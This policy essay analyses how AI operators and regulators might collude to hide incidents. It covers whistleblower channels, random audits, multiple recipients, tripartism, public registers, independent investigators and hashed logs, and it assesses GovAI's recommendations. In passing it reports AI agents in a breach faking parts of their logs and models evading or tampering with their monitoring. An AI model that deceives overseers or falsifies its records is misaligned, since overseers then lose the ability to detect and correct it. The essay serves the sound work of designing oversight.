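The tool sends employees' reports to the AI Office, which also receives the operators' incident reports. It could therefore expose an operator that conceals an incident without the office's help, but it would do little against collusion that involves the office. Two related channels, one for the public and one for downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model), have the same limitation. Neither is anonymous, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* and its *AI Act Complaints Tool*. A downstream provider may be among the first to notice a problem with a model, but it may not want to complain by name about a supplier it depends on.

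Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people have used the Californian or European channels. The yearly reports on employees' disclosures from California's Attorney General start in 2027. AI CERTs, a certification company and a weak source for this, found no figures for the AI Act tool in early 2026. It reports that a similar Commission tool for large online platforms received 20 submissions in 2024, and that an older one for antitrust receives about 100 messages a year. If the AI Act tool attracts similar numbers, many operators will go years without a tip, whether or not they are hiding anything.

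### Why should a regulator sometimes act without a tip?

Anonymity gives an employee little protection if the operator can work out who reported. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with a principal (here the regulator), an agent who may misbehave (the operator) and a monitor who sees what the agent does (an employee). The operator threatens to punish the employee if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator investigates only after a report, the operator can infer from any investigation that someone reported, and so knows when to retaliate. In the model, a regulator who is too responsive to reports stops receiving them.

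The solution is to make an investigation a less reliable sign that someone has talked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one engineer knows about an incident, and that the operator will end her career if the regulator investigates, which would cost her $1 million. If the regulator investigates after every report and never otherwise, reporting costs her the full $1 million. If it instead investigates 90 percent of the time after a report and 40 percent of the time without one, she expects to lose $900,000 by reporting and $400,000 by staying silent, so reporting adds only $500,000 to her expected loss. The operator also loses more by making the threat, because it may have to dismiss an engineer who stayed silent to keep the threat credible.

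This protection requires the regulator to spend time on cases that nobody reported and to leave some true reports unanswered. An AI regulator overseeing ten operators could probably manage this, for example by asking each for logs at random times. If someone outside the enforcement team chose the times, as software chooses the auditors in Gujarat, a lenient official could not simply avoid looking.

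The scheme also relies on the regulator to keep the employee's identity secret, but a colluding official could tell the operator who complained. When the regulator's own inspectors objected in the Southwest case, the agency took one of them off his duties. Employees are therefore safer if they can choose which authority to approach.

Having several witnesses doesn't guarantee reliable reports either. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, modelled a potential abuser and several possible victims. When the punishment is large relative to what the offender gains, each victim is more willing to report if she expects the others to report too. Reports can then depend so heavily on these expectations that they reveal almost nothing about whether an offence took place, and offences become more likely. One remedy is a smaller punishment. Engineers who learn of an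 incident aren't its victims, so the result applies only loosely to them. It is more relevant to the EU than to California because the EU's fines are larger.

### Sending each report to several authorities

An official who buries a report takes a bigger risk if another authority has a copy. In the earlier example of an official offered a share of the operator's $5 million gain, she no longer benefited from staying silent once her chance of exposure rose from 5 to 25 percent. A second authority with an independent 21 percent chance of exposing her would raise it to that level. The operator could try to win over the second authority too, but it would then have to pay two officials out of the same gain.

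Adding recipients can also make each one less attentive. Suppose a single authority ignores 30 percent of the reports it should follow up. If two authorities each ignore 30 percent independently, only 9 percent go unanswered. But if each ignores 60 percent because it assumes the other will act, 36 percent go unanswered, which is worse than having one authority. In this example, adding a second authority helps only if each ignores less than about 55 percent.

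The authorities also need to have different interests. Two offices of the same state government may both want to protect a large local employer, but an authority in New York or Brussels has less reason to protect a company in San Francisco.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares the systems on seven features, including who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. The study is meant to guide the design of reporting systems, and it doesn't measure collusion or cover whistleblowing.

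One example in Wei and Heim supports having more than one source of reports. About 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA, according to a study they cite. Most reports come through one main system, but air traffic staff supply 7 percent of the total and add details to another 7 percent that others had already reported. Few people have a reason to hide a bird strike, so these figures show how extra sources fill accidental gaps but are weaker evidence about deliberate ones.

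Cybersecurity shows the drawback of having several regulators. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap, and Wei and Heim argue that this makes it hard to combine the data and learn from it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids some duplication by letting companies report an accident once and forwarding the report to the relevant agencies.

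A similar centre for AI incidents could automatically copy every report to all of the authorities and name one to lead. The others could then ask why the lead authority had closed a case, without having to investigate it again. The copying would have to be automatic, because a centre that chose which reports to forward could also suppress them.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for AI developers, proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers share information about incidents and near misses with governments, independent experts and each other. Only developers that contribute would receive reports from the rest. The aim was to spread safety lessons, but this might also deter collusion, since a competitor could gain by exposing an incident that a regulator had ignored. However, a competitor with incidents of its own might keep quiet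 in the hope that others would do the same.

### Could public interest groups watch the regulator?

Officials in different agencies may still have similar careers and similar worries. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, therefore proposed bringing in a group from outside government, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would have three powers:

- It would see all the information that the regulator sees.
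- It would have a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
- It would have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the firm.

The usual defences against capture, such as rotating officials and narrowing their discretion, also damage useful cooperation. An official who will never see a firm again has little reason to forgive an honest mistake, and the firm has little reason to do more than the rules require. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep long relationships between officials and firms, and to add a group that could punish the regulator for failing to punish the firm. If an official closed a case as a favour, the group would have the file and could bring the case itself, so the favour would be worth much less.

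Their clearest example is workplace safety in Australia, where most states were adopting a version of the idea. An elected union representative could accompany the government inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive copies of the report and later letters. If the inspector did nothing, the representative could pursue enforcement. The workers had an obvious interest in the result and knew the workplace well.

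The group watching the regulator could itself be captured, and appointing another group to watch it would only move the problem. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the group's seat contestable, with rival groups competing for it and leaders within each group competing for election. A group that went easy on a firm would risk losing its seat to a rival that accused it of selling out. This works only if members of many groups can find out what the regulator has agreed with firms.

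That condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. An incident file may describe how a model got past its monitoring or how an intruder could reach its weights, and a file shared with many groups will probably leak. The groups also need specialists who can understand it, many of whom work for AI companies or depend on them for access, as METR did when it accepted free credits from OpenAI. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that legal rights are of little use to a group without money and technical advice, and suggested public funding.

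They didn't require the group to be selfless. Car rental firms, for example, could help enforce rules on car quality. For AI, the counterpart might be an association of companies whose systems AI agents have attacked. Its members would have the skill to understand an incident and a reason to want it investigated, although some would also be customers of the agents' operators.

The evidence for tripartism is thin. In *Tripartism* (1991), the article that preceded the book, Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as "purely theoretical" and called for trials. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that they underestimated how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. The objection is fair for a single permanent group, which would soon have its own relationship with the operators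 to protect.

### Publication and the candour it might cost

Regulators could publish a register showing, for each incident report, when the incident was discovered, when the report arrived, the type of incident and what the regulator did. Outsiders could then look for late reports and for operators whose cases always closed quickly. They could not do this with the anonymised yearly totals that California plans to publish.

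Collusion would be easiest to hide in decisions that an event was not reportable, because a register leaves those events out. A law could require operators and regulators to write a short, dated explanation whenever they made that decision about a borderline event. If an official had to explain why a model's deception didn't increase catastrophic risk, an auditor could compare her argument with her decisions about other operators. Explanations would also help expose evasion by companies. Wei and Heim describe car makers that told NHTSA that faults were not safety-related, and one of them later recalled cars for the same faults. The requirement would fail if staff avoided writing down that an event had raised a question, and many of the explanations would probably turn into standard text.

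The main argument against publication is that people are more honest in private. The usual model for private reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and hazards. The FAA considers the reports, but NASA collects them because it has no power over airlines, and it removes identifying details. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim say it has provided information that no other source did. In a survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

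The success of ASRS has been hard to repeat. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality alone evidently wasn't enough to persuade most companies to join. Unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have few unions and compete fiercely, so an AI reporting system could easily struggle to attract and keep participants too.

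ASRS also supports narrower secrecy than California's. It protects individuals who volunteer information about mistakes, whereas SB 53 keeps confidential the reports that companies must file by law. Companies have to file those reports whether or not they want to, and carmakers still send NHTSA thousands of crash reports a year although the agency publishes most of each one. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both encourage learning and hold companies responsible, and suggested running a separate system for each purpose. An AI regulator could keep employees' voluntary reports of near misses confidential and publish more about the compulsory ones.

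Publication gives operators more reason to want silence. If the prospect of publicity doubled the operator's gain in the bribery example, the chance of exposure needed to deter the official would also double, to 50 percent. A regulator can limit this effect by publishing mainly its own actions, such as dates, decisions and reasons, and holding back the technical account for some months. This would make a lenient official easier to catch without embarrassing the operator as much. Removing the operator's name would help less than it does in aviation, because there are so few frontier companies that most readers could guess it.

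### Investigators and logs that neither side controls

A regulator that investigates a serious incident may have to examine its own mistakes. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that could make them look bad, and that agencies without regulatory powers face less of this pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but can't write rules or fine anyone. It doesn't approve aircraft, so it has no earlier approval to defend when one crashes. Companies cooperate with its investigations partly because taking part gives them access to what the investigators find.

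After the Hugging Face breach, a body with legal powers could have set the scope of its own inquiry and asked what OpenAI knew in May, which METR could not do.

But the NTSB model depends on investigators learning that an incident has happened. An aircraft accident is usually impossible to hide, but an operator and a regulator could keep quiet about an AI model that tampered with its monitoring. To learn of such incidents, an independent board would need its own sources, such as a whistleblower channel or copies of the operators' reports.

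It would also need records. Wei and Heim point out that companies sometimes keep fewer documents because they fear lawsuits, so a duty to report may be of limited use without a duty to preserve evidence. A law could require operators to log their agents' actions automatically and keep the logs for several years. But these logs would come from the company under scrutiny, unlike the readings from China's automated air monitors.

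Agents or employees could alter such logs, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of theirs. To guard against this, the operator could send an outside body a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from the logs that changes with almost any edit to them. An investigator could later recalculate the hash and compare it with the original to see whether anyone had changed the logs, and the outside body would never have to read them. This wouldn't help if the logs were false or incomplete when the operator calculated the hash, so the logging system must also be out of the model's reach.

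### Which of GovAI's recommendations address collusion?

GovAI, a research organisation, made seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September 2026. The paper argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that serious incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety. It notes, for example, that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation even when an operator reports an incident. The recommendations are mainly meant to improve information about AI failures, and some would do more about collusion than others.

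| GovAI's recommendation | Main effect | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Widens the duty | Indirect |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Widens the duty | Indirect |
| Independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Moves the inquiry to someone else | Direct |
| More reliable attribution of agents | Links an incident to an operator | Direct, if outsiders can use it |
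| Specify what data developers must preserve | Protects evidence | Direct, if an outsider can obtain the data |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Encourages honesty | Could help or harm |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | Improves follow-up | Some, because more people learn of the incident |

Widening the duty to report can do a lot of good by itself. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key, and consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1 percent in states that closed it. But a wider duty doesn't stop collusion, because an official who is willing to ignore a serious incident can ignore a near miss too.

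Reporting near misses as well would, however, make it easier to detect an operator that withholds reports. If an honest operator expected to file one report every two years, it would file none in a given year about 61 percent of the time. If near misses raised the expected number to five a year, it would file none less than 1 percent of the time.

Safe harbours spare operators some penalties if they report promptly and fully. They carry the risk seen in the Southwest case unless a second official has to confirm that the operator has met the conditions.

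The effect of independent investigations depends on who decides that an incident is "sufficiently serious" to need one. If the regulator decides, a colluding official can prevent the investigation by calling the incident minor. The law could instead let investigators open cases themselves and require that they receive a copy of every report and every written decision that an event was not reportable.
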